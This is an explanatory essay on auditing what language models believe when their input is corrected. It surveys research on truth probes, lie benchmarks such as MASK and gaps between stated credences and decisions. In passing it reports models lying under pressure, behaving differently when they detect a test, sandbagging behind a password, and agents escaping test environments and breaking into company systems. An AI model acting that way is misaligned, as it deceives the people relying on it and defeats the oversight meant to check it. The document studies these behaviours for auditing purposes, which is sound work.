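# Auditing what AI models would believe under corrected or complete information

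## The question the audit asks, and what belief means for a language model

Auditing a language model's beliefs under corrected information means finding out what the model would take to be true, and what it would then advise or do, if someone corrected a false statement in its input or supplied a missing fact. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it, and assistants like ChatGPT are built on one. This kind of auditing is part of AI safety research, where auditors try to work out why a model behaved as it did. It also draws on an older philosophical question about how anyone can tell what another system believes.

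In an invented case, a hospital's AI assistant reads a patient's chart and recommends amoxicillin for a chest infection. The patient is allergic to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a penicillin, but nobody entered the allergy in the chart. An auditor wants to know what the assistant would have advised, and what it would have believed about the patient, if the chart had been complete. The auditor can add the allergy to the chart and ask again. If the assistant switches to a drug from another family, the gap in the chart probably explains the mistake. If it still recommends amoxicillin, it may have overlooked the new line, not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, or favour the drug for a reason unrelated to the patient. The advice is the same in all three cases, so the auditor also has to find out what the assistant believes.

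The added line is a correcting edit, a change to the input that replaces a false statement with a true one or adds a missing fact, and leaves the rest alone. A counterfactual belief is the belief the assistant would hold if its information were corrected or completed in this way.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text it has when it answers, which consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents, and the conversation so far. In the hospital case, the chart is part of the context. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. At the end, it assigns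 a probability to every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". Software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random with those probabilities as weights. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. The same chart can therefore produce amoxicillin on one run and another drug on the next, so if an auditor compares a single answer before the edit with a single answer after it, any difference may be due to chance.

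The parameters are the numbers that training fixes, and they store the model's general knowledge. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model the beginnings of passages from much of the internet, each time adjusting the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. Later, fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly. The parameters normally don't change after release. A standard model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, although it can learn from its context during a conversation. So the assistant's knowledge of pharmacology comes from its parameters, and its knowledge of this patient comes from the chart. The correcting edit changes only what it knows about the patient.

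The philosopher David Chalmers similarly distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgements. A person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, but makes an active judgement only at a particular moment. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) places standing beliefs in a network's parameters and active judgements in its activations.

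### What an auditor can do with the answer

One use of the audit is to tell error from intent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detectors, notes that a single dangerous action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also held a bad goal gives more reason to expect further harm. Chalmers gives an example in which a model may believe that lenders often refuse loans to members of some group, or may have those refusals as its goal. Because the two can lead to very different conduct, an auditor needs to know the model's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself.

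The audit could also help forecast how a model would act in situations that are hard to test. Auditors can't start an epidemic to see how a hospital assistant would ration drugs, and a simulated epidemic may not convince the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, would spoil the result because the model could change its behavior to suit the test. Cooney and colleagues add that researchers have no real examples of the systems that worry them most, highly capable models that lie strategically about their goals. An auditor who knew what a model would believe in a real emergency, and how it acts on such beliefs, would have some basis for predicting its behavior without staging the emergency.

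The audit can also check whether advice depends on the right facts. In the hospital example, it should depend on the patient's allergy but not on their surname. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It might rely on an applicant's race or gender while giving a respectable justification that mentions neither. Asking the model for its reasons would not expose this, but changing one fact at a time might, since the recommendation should change with a relevant qualification but not with the applicant's race.

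### Four standards for a belief

For an audit, a belief is a state that leads a model to treat a proposition as true across questions, inferences and actions. One correct statement is therefore weak evidence of belief. For example, an assistant hardly believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin if it mentions the allergy when asked but then prescribes amoxicillin and tells the nurse that any antibiotic will do. This definition of belief applies whether or not the model is conscious. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

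Economists have good ways of getting at a person's credences. They can offer bets, or pay for forecasts by a rule that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score a forecaster who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If the forecaster's real credence is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²,

which is largest at x = p. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this transfers to language models, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. They also thought in 2024 that models' behaviour was too thin to reveal stable beliefs. An experimenter can, on the other hand, inspect and alter every number inside a model. They therefore propose to look for beliefs there, and they set four standards for an internal state that might count as one. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

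The first criterion is *accuracy*, which means the state should track the truth on matters where the model ought to know it. One way to look for such a state is to train a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that other researchers had trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

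This standard fits the hospital case awkwardly, because the assistant there has decent evidence for its false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They concede that this has philosophical appeal, since whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into terrible beliefs, as Descartes's demon might trick a person. But reasonableness is much harder to test, and they think true beliefs better explain a model's success. They plan to identify the belief-like state using settled facts first, then use it to look for false beliefs. An audit of mistaken beliefs depends on that second step, which is an extrapolation.

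*Coherence* requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If a method finds strong belief in "Seven is larger than two" and strong disbelief in "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it fails this requirement, and the auditor cannot tell what the model believes. A model with credence 0.9 in a statement should have credence of about 0.1 in its negation. An auditor can check this without knowing whether the statement is true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, are coherent in much the same way.

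*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the state works across subjects. A state that marks truth for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities is not uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity in actual models: Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern for truth could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. An auditor needs it because no one trains a probe on facts about this particular patient, so the method used to read the assistant's belief about the allergy has to be trained on other facts.

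*Use* requires that the state help determine what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. An experimenter finds the activation that seems to encode "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shifts it towards representing that claim as false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was relying on that state. If it still chooses the umbrella, the state fails this requirement, even if it accurately separated truths from falsehoods. Such tests are harder to design for more important beliefs, because a belief's effect depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with more true beliefs, but would use them quite differently.

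All four standards concern beliefs at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what to require of beliefs as they change during training or a conversation. This gap matters for the audit because a state could meet every standard and still change erratically when someone corrects the chart.

### Belief as whatever predicts conduct

Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's stricter version requires the system's actions to be sufficiently predictable on the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. Neither version requires consciousness, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could qualify.

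The idea goes back to work on "radical interpretation" in the 1970s. David Lewis imagined working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the complete physical facts about him. Donald Davidson let his interpreter use only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers suggests a computational version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, parameters, activations, inputs and outputs, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings.

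Interpretationism suits auditors in one respect, because ascribing a belief on this view means predicting behavior in untested cases. The view also lends itself to measurement. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted much of how highly capable models answer varied questions about that case. However, different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behavior. The assistant might recommend amoxicillin because it wants to cure the patient and knows of no allergy, or because it knows of the allergy and wants to do harm. The recommendation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the two predict different answers when the chart is corrected, at least if an assistant that wants to do harm does not suspect an audit.

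Chalmers's programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, meaning what it believes, wants, supposes and intends, and with what credence. He argues that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside a model is not enough, because the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For the hospital assistant, it might contain a goal (cure the infection), a judgement (no penicillin allergy, credence 0.95) and an action (recommend amoxicillin). An auditor with such a log could correct the chart and see whether the judgement about the allergy changed. No one can produce such a log yet. Chalmers says that the field lacks broad and reliable techniques, and each existing method captures only some of what a log would need.

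He identifies two principles in philosophical theories of what a mental state is about. One ties content to information, so that a state represents cats if it tends to occur when cats are around. The other ties content to use, so that a state represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey informational, causal, structural and other accounts of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. This is evidence that models have internal representations, but it is less settled whether they use those representations as a believer would.

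Sceptics think talk of belief is unnecessary. A common argument is that a language model fundamentally only predicts sequences of words, so it does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it succeeds. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans, who are partly its product, track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise predict text about medicine better by keeping track of which drugs are penicillins. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no state that meets their standards for belief.

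Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, an auditor should not treat the assistant's output "the patient has no allergies" as an assertion. But something inside the assistant could still guide its prescriptions and change with the patient's chart, and the audit could examine that instead.

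A chatbot may be role-playing, producing a character's lines much as a novelist does, and a reader can say what a character thinks without attributing the thought to the author. Role-play explains a good deal of chatbot talk, but it seems a weaker reason to drop the question of belief. An assistant playing a careful doctor still makes recommendations that may or may not depend on the allergy, and hospitals act on them. Chalmers thinks auditors can sidestep the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target. Role-play still leaves auditors with the question of whose belief is under discussion.

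### The model, the conversation and the persona

At least three things could be what holds a language model's beliefs. One is the trained model, with its fixed parameters. Another is a single running conversation, which combines the model with one particular context. The third is a persona, a character the model adopts that may appear in many conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that what users talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

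The hospital case shows how the beliefs of the trained model, the conversation and the persona can differ. If a nurse adds the allergy to the chart during a conversation, the assistant believes in that conversation that the patient is allergic. The trained model has not changed, so if another ward opens a new conversation with the old chart, the assistant will recommend amoxicillin again. A medical school might also ask the assistant to play a junior doctor who has not seen the allergy note, so that students can practise catching the error. Even with the corrected chart in the context, the assistant should still recommend amoxicillin in that role. If a student steps outside the exercise and asks whether the drug is safe, it should say no. The edit has changed the belief of the conversation but not that of the persona or the trained model, so an auditor who reads only the junior doctor's lines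 would wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

Training can produce the reverse situation. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to treat every user as female, or every user as male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The chat contained no evidence either way. When the user asked one of these models to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. The belief, if that is the right word, came from the model's parameters. A user who mentioned being a man might well correct it for the rest of that conversation, but the next one would probably start from "female" again.

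Role-play is not always separate from belief. Cooney and colleagues warn that some prompts meant to make a model lie, including role-play prompts, may make it sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its statement is no longer a lie. An auditor who uses a role to give a model a corrected fact faces the opposite risk, that the model will say what its character would say without believing it.

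### Evidence that a model believes something

An appendix to *Did you lie?* sorts evidence about what a model believes into behavioural evidence, internal evidence and evidence from how the model acquired the belief, which it calls instillation. It does not claim that any one of these is sufficient.

Behavioural evidence includes what a model says, in its answer or in its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before answering), and what an observer can infer from its conduct. A model's stated belief is what it says when asked, and its revealed belief is what an observer infers from its choices or from the probabilities it gives to continuations. To test models trained to assume the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues wrote questions, unlike those in training, on which the user's gender mattered without being the topic. The models built on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B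 acted on the intended gender in 78 per cent of cases on average, against 60 per cent for those built on the previous version, Qwen 3.5 27B. Even a perfectly consistent believer would fall short of 100 per cent, because it could often answer such questions without drawing on the belief. An earlier model from another group, also meant to assume a female user, assumed a male one 23 per cent of the time, which makes it harder to say that this model believes its user is a woman.

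Behaviour can mislead in other ways. A model that researchers have trained to do badly at mathematics unless a password appears may have learned a reflex, without any belief that it is holding back. Questioning can also create the belief it is meant to detect. Researchers sometimes write the first words of a model's answer. Cooney and colleagues think a neutral opening such as "The answer is" may well do no harm, but an opening that contains part of the answer could change what the model believes. The hospital auditor would make this mistake by asking, "Given the penicillin allergy, is amoxicillin safe?"

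Internal evidence comes from the model's activations. Besides probes, researchers use methods that break activations into separate features, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to explain another model's activations. These methods could reveal a belief the model never expresses, but Cooney and colleagues say it is hard to get internal evidence that is both reliable and general.

Evidence from instillation is based on what someone put into the model, through its context or training. It is reasonable to assume that an assistant accepts a plausible chart entry, but less reasonable to assume this for an implausible one. Cooney and colleagues note that a model may not fully adopt a false or implausible claim just because it appears in the prompt.

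Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed a rule they could apply to a large set of conversations, and they credit a model with a belief if any of three conditions holds:

- the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it
- the model denies the statement under some pressure or incentive, but affirms it with high probability once a minimal edit removes the pressure and leaves no competing one
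- the model does well on training material that it could not have mastered without taking the statement to be true

The condition about pressure is already a small counterfactual audit. If the assistant's instructions told it to promote one manufacturer's products, the auditor would delete that instruction, keep the chart, and see whether the assistant's account of the patient changed. The condition about context is convenient for labelling data but too weak for an audit. Under it, the hospital assistant would count as believing that the patient has the allergy as soon as the line appeared in the chart, even if the assistant had overlooked it. The auditor wants to know, among other things, whether the assistant overlooked that line.

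Testing an audit method is also circular, however researchers sort the evidence. They can confirm that a test model secretly believes something only if they have already detected the belief in some setting. They can therefore test the method only on beliefs that show up somewhere, and it may fail on beliefs that never do.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal evidence is not enough without behaviour. Their main argument relies on the difference between believing a proposition and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A doctor who finds an ambiguous note about a rash may treat the patient as allergic because a mistake could be fatal, even while thinking an allergy unlikely. An accepted proposition guides action, stays fairly consistent with other commitments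 and can appear in many subjects, so it may meet the same standards as a belief. Current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, but belief responds to evidence and holds steady across contexts, while acceptance shifts with the practical stakes. An auditor could test for this difference by keeping the ambiguous note fixed and changing how harmful a mistake would be, then restoring the original stakes and changing the note.

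Friedman and Duede draw support from neuroscience. Someone studying only an ostrich feather would never think of flight; they would need to know that birds fly before asking what feathers contribute. A more instructive example is electric fish, which shift their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Scientists mapped this response by applying signals across the whole fish. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produces narrow, local signals and that the broad ones are mostly communication. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend watching behaviour while varying training, instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model retains.

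Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods. They are closer to Herrmann and Levinstein than they seem, since the use standard already requires that an internal state affect output, and the dispute is mostly over where to begin. The case for starting with a model's internals has weakened since 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could write that models do no long-term planning. Hollinsworth and colleagues now describe agents that escaped their test environments and broke into companies' systems. Such conduct gives an interpreter far more behaviour to work with, but it also gives a model more reason to manage how it appears. Friedman and Duede grant that models' reports about their own workings are often misleading, and that a model may act differently when it detects an observer. In the hospital example, an assistant that recognised the corrected chart as a test could recommend the safe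 drug for that reason alone.

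## When what a model says and what it does disagree

An assistant that says a patient is allergic to penicillin but still prescribes amoxicillin has a stated belief that conflicts with its revealed one. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. In one test, they asked a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations and, in separate chats, had it choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. Across 23 general questions of this kind, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle shifted by 0.37 on average when the question became a concrete case.

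Not all of these shifts are contradictions. A model can disapprove of stereotypes and still expect a nurse in a story to be a woman, because one is a view about what should happen and the other is a prediction. An auditor interested in belief has to compare two responses that depend on the same proposition. Researchers have done this in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- comparing a model's answer to a question with the probabilities it gives to the next token
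- comparing what it states under pressure with what it answers when asked neutrally
- comparing its stated credence with its decision

A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

### Stated answers and next-token probabilities

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared models' stated answers with what they call revealed beliefs, using dice, coins and simple choices. To get a stated answer, they gave the model a multiple-choice question, such as the probability that a fair die lands on face 2. To get a revealed belief, they described the same die, stopped after "The die lands on face", and read off the probability the model gave each number. They ran over 500 variations on open-weight models from the first half of 2024, including Llama 3 70B, so the scores are now out of date.

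The larger models nearly always stated that the faces of a single die were equally likely, but their next-token probabilities favoured face 1. They favoured option A even more strongly when a person in the text chose at random among options labelled A, B, C and D. Llama 3 70B also gave "Left" a higher probability than "Right" when the text described them as equally likely, and swapping their order did not fully reverse this. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions did not reduce these biases.

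Mondal and colleagues treat these probabilities as the model's exact beliefs, which seems too strong. The sentence about the die describes one roll in one piece of text, and the model is predicting what the writer put next. If writers pick some numbers more often than others, a good predictor will favour those numbers even if it treats real dice as fair. Similarly, a person who understands probability may still be bad at making up random numbers.

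Their experiments with added facts are more useful to an auditor, because adding a fact is a kind of correcting edit. When the text included the fact that the roll was even, the next-token probabilities for odd numbers fell close to zero. The stated answers often did not reflect this information. When the roll was both even and greater than two, the stated answers of ten of the eleven models were wrong at least 95 per cent of the time. Yet eight of the eleven gave next-token probabilities within 0.12 of the correct value for every face. An auditor who relied on the stated answers would have concluded that these models had not used the new facts.

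Irrelevant facts also shifted the next-token probabilities. When the text mentioned an earlier roll and explained that it had no bearing on the next one, the probabilities still moved towards or away from the earlier result. This effect was no weaker in the larger models than in the smaller ones. So a shift in next-token probabilities after an edit is not enough to show that the model drew the right conclusion from the new fact, because the mere presence of a number may have caused the shift.

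### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's information fixed and changes its incentive to tell the truth. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made to get someone to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 test cases is built around a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass.

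The researchers establish the model's belief separately by asking about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. If the answers don't agree, or the model does not know, they record that it has no belief and do not count a lie. Otherwise, a second language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral one. Vague replies count as evasion. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict on lying matched theirs in 86.4 per cent of cases.

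Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for some of them, including 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 44.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 63 per cent for Grok 2. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are no guide to the systems of late 2026. The relation to scale may last longer. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

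The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o would admit to lying. After it answered, they asked a follow-up question designed to release it from the pressure, for example by taking it out of its assigned role. Excluding evasive answers, its account of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is decent evidence that the pressure changed what the model said rather than what it believed.

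The benchmark's most important design rule is that a pressure prompt must not contain new evidence. If a prompt claimed that recent research had overturned the poverty figure, a model might change its answer because its belief had changed, not because it was under pressure. In a counterfactual audit, the auditor wants to change the information without changing the incentives. The correction therefore should not be presented as, for example, a reprimand from the hospital's lawyers, which could put pressure on the model to change its answer.

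MASK depends on the neutral answer being sincere. A model that told the same lie in every setting would be scored as honest but mistaken. Researchers have since looked for such lies in the model's activations. MASK also compares only statements, so it cannot detect a model whose statements agree with each other but whose decisions do not follow them.

### Stated credences and decisions

An assistant that states a 30 per cent risk of a disease but orders no test may not be contradicting itself, because its decision depends on its preferences as well as its beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to check a model's credence without knowing its preferences.

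Researchers show the model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate context, they show the same details and ask for a decision. They use separate contexts because a model that has just stated a probability may choose an action to match it. Gu and colleagues saw this in their work on preferences, where models in a single chat tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Asking people for a belief can also alter the choice that follows, and people can't forget the question, but researchers can start a language model afresh as often as they like.

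Next, Yamin and colleagues ask whether any roughly rational agent who really held the stated credence could have made the model's decisions. Suppose that the credence is p and that u(a, ill) and u(a, well) are the values the agent places on taking action a when the patient is ill or well. The agent takes each action with some probability q(a), and chooses these probabilities to maximise

Σ q(a) · [p · u(a, ill) + (1 − p) · u(a, well)] − C(q).

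The sum is the expected value of the agent's choices. C(q) is a penalty that lets the agent fall short of perfect maximisation. With one choice of C, the agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. With another, it balances expected value against staying close to a default behaviour, as much language model training does. Almost any coherent agent fits this formula, including many cautious or inattentive ones.

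The values may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the chart. Otherwise, anyone could explain any pattern of decisions, whatever credence the model stated, by supposing that the model assigns a higher value to testing patients with certain charts. With this restriction, the chart can affect the decision only by affecting p, which implies two testable conditions.

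The first is *conditional independence*. Among patients with the same stated risk, the model's decision should not help predict who is ill. If it does, the model used information in its decision that it left out of the stated risk. The condition still holds for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as people often do, so those habits can't explain a failure.

The second is *monotonicity*. As the stated risk p rises, the model should move towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. For each action a, let d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, well), which measures how much better the action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. The average of d(a), weighted by how often the model takes each action, should never fall as p rises. The researchers do not know d(a), so they sort patients into five groups by stated risk and search by computer for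 values of d(a) that would make the average rise from group to group. If there are none, no set of preferences could reconcile the stated risks with the decisions.

Both conditions are needed. A model that chose its stated risks and decisions at random would pass the independence test, since its decisions would reveal nothing about anyone, but its risks would not guide its decisions. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its statements and decisions match those of some agent of this general kind who holds the stated credence. No test could establish more without making assumptions about preferences or looking inside the model. A model that deliberately kept its false statements and its decisions consistent with each other would still pass.

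### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30 per cent risk of kidney disease. It orders a test for 400 of them, of whom 180 (45 per cent) have the disease. Of the 600 it does not test, 120 (20 per cent) have it.

The stated risk is perfectly calibrated, because 300 of the 1,000 patients are ill. But anyone who also knew which patients the model chose to test could predict illness more accurately, by giving a risk of 45 per cent for those patients and 20 per cent for the rest. So the model's decisions contain information about the patients that the stated risk does not. If the stated risk had reflected all the information the model used, about 30 per cent of each group would have been ill.

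The average squared error of the predictions can measure the gap. Predicting 0.30 for everyone gives an error of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Using the decisions as well gives 0.4 × (0.45 × 0.55) + 0.6 × (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.195, about 7 per cent lower. A small percentage reduction can therefore reflect a large difference between the patients a model tests and those it does not.

A gap between what a model says and what it does can arise without the model hiding anything. The model may be rounding, so that it says "30 per cent" for patients it rates anywhere from 25 to 35 and tests those near the top. A gap could also arise if the model gives its estimate in one context and makes its decision in another. If it reasons afresh each time and reaches a slightly different estimate, the decision will reflect details of the chart that the stated number missed. An auditor who finds such a gap knows that the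 stated credence is incomplete, but still has to find out why.

### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues studied four medical settings. Two used real patient data, one on structural heart disease, including electrocardiogram readings, and the other on diabetes. The remaining two, fever and crying in children, used probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. In each setting, the researchers sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The AI model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

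They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the independence test, so the decisions always carried some information that the stated risks lacked. Adjusting the risks to match the actual frequency of disease did not remove the failure. The amount of information the decisions added varied widely, though. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error, as in the worked example. A small negative figure means it did not help.

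| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |

Llama 4 Scout left out about three times as much as the other models on average, mostly because of its results on diabetes. The average gaps for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The size of the gap depended as much on the task as on the model. On heart disease, every model had a substantial gap, and DeepSeek-R1, which had almost no gap on diabetes, had the largest.

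The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, the decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated risk rose. Six more were compatible with monotonicity but did not show a clear rise at every step, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it. So the stated risks usually helped predict the decisions, even where they were incomplete.

The researchers also checked the stated risks alone by telling each model that they would score its probability by squared error, as the Brier score does. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout's changed much more, so its "belief" about a patient depended partly on how the researchers asked for it.

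The other check resembles a counterfactual audit because it involves a missing fact. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 30 per cent without knowing whether the patient has diabetes. It gives diabetes a probability of one half, and states that the risk would be 50 per cent with diabetes and 20 per cent without. Those two risks average 35 per cent, not 30, so the model's present credence is inconsistent with the credences it would have if it learned the missing fact. Yamin and colleagues found inconsistencies of this kind in all the models, usually much larger than in a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and models whose stated credences matched their decisions did not necessarily do well on this check. A model may therefore act on its stated credence and still be a poor guide to how new information would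 change that credence.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred credence per case predicts much of what capable models answer. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, the model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

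For each case, 16 outputs were collected from separate prompts. Three were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice between five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One had no special instructions, and the rest used three framings that should lead to the same choice. For example, a model can be told to screen the patient if the risk is at least 33.3 per cent, told that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score would say yes in all three whenever it puts the risk above one third.

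The statistical model assumes a single hidden credence z for each case. The probability that the language model answers yes to a given question then follows

log[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α + β · log[z / (1 − z)], with β greater than zero.

A larger β means that the language model switches more sharply from no to yes as z rises, while α and β together determine the value of z at which the two answers are equally likely. This value can differ between questions, but a higher z must always make yes more likely. The researchers infer z from some of the outputs and use it to predict the others.

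For the most capable models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, the likelihood reports alone predicted decisions well, and the decisions alone predicted reports well. These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in outputs. They remained fairly accurate when the researchers fitted the relation between reports and decisions in two of the areas and applied it to the third. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. Weaker models, such as the small Gemma 3 4B, were much less predictable.

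For the best models, predictions based on a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that the full set of outputs gave. The share was considerably lower for weak models. An auditor of a strong model can therefore often get a good estimate of its credence by asking for it once, at least on questions like these.

This is compatible with the medical results, because a stated probability can predict nearly all of a model's decisions and still miss the small part that is related to who is ill. Smolin and Wilder tested their inferred credence for this and also found a leftover connection between decisions and the truth, but for capable models it was small, below 5 per cent on their relative scale.

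They also tested how much a credence depends on the reasoning that precedes it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations with the same model about the same patient can therefore lead to different beliefs, and a decision in one is better predicted by a credence stated in that conversation than by one stated in the other. If an auditor asks for the credence and the decision in the same conversation, the model may match its action to its words, but asking in separate conversations adds differences that have nothing to do with dishonesty. An auditor can address both problems by copying the same reasoning into two new conversations and asking for the credence in one and the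 decision in the other, which is close to what Smolin and Wilder did.

### Bets and games

Other research is less favourable. Arka Pal and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models bet on events in the direction their beliefs would suggest. Smolin and Wilder cite this work as evidence that stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. For example, a model might give an event a 60 per cent chance but turn down a bet on it that pays two to one.

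A model can have a stable credence and still refuse that bet, though the refusal looks irrational if the only goal is to win points. The model may require a credence of 70 per cent before it accepts any bet. It would then turn down many good bets but still accept the likelier ones, and an observer who knows its threshold could predict its choices. Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in their weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to say yes when a decision was framed as a bet. They note that this might reflect caution about risk. In the strongest models, the difference between framings largely disappeared.

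Strategic games are a harder test. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game with hidden information: repeated two-player games with two actions, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who does not know a secret word. The researchers asked the models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, and trained probes to read the same facts from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons.

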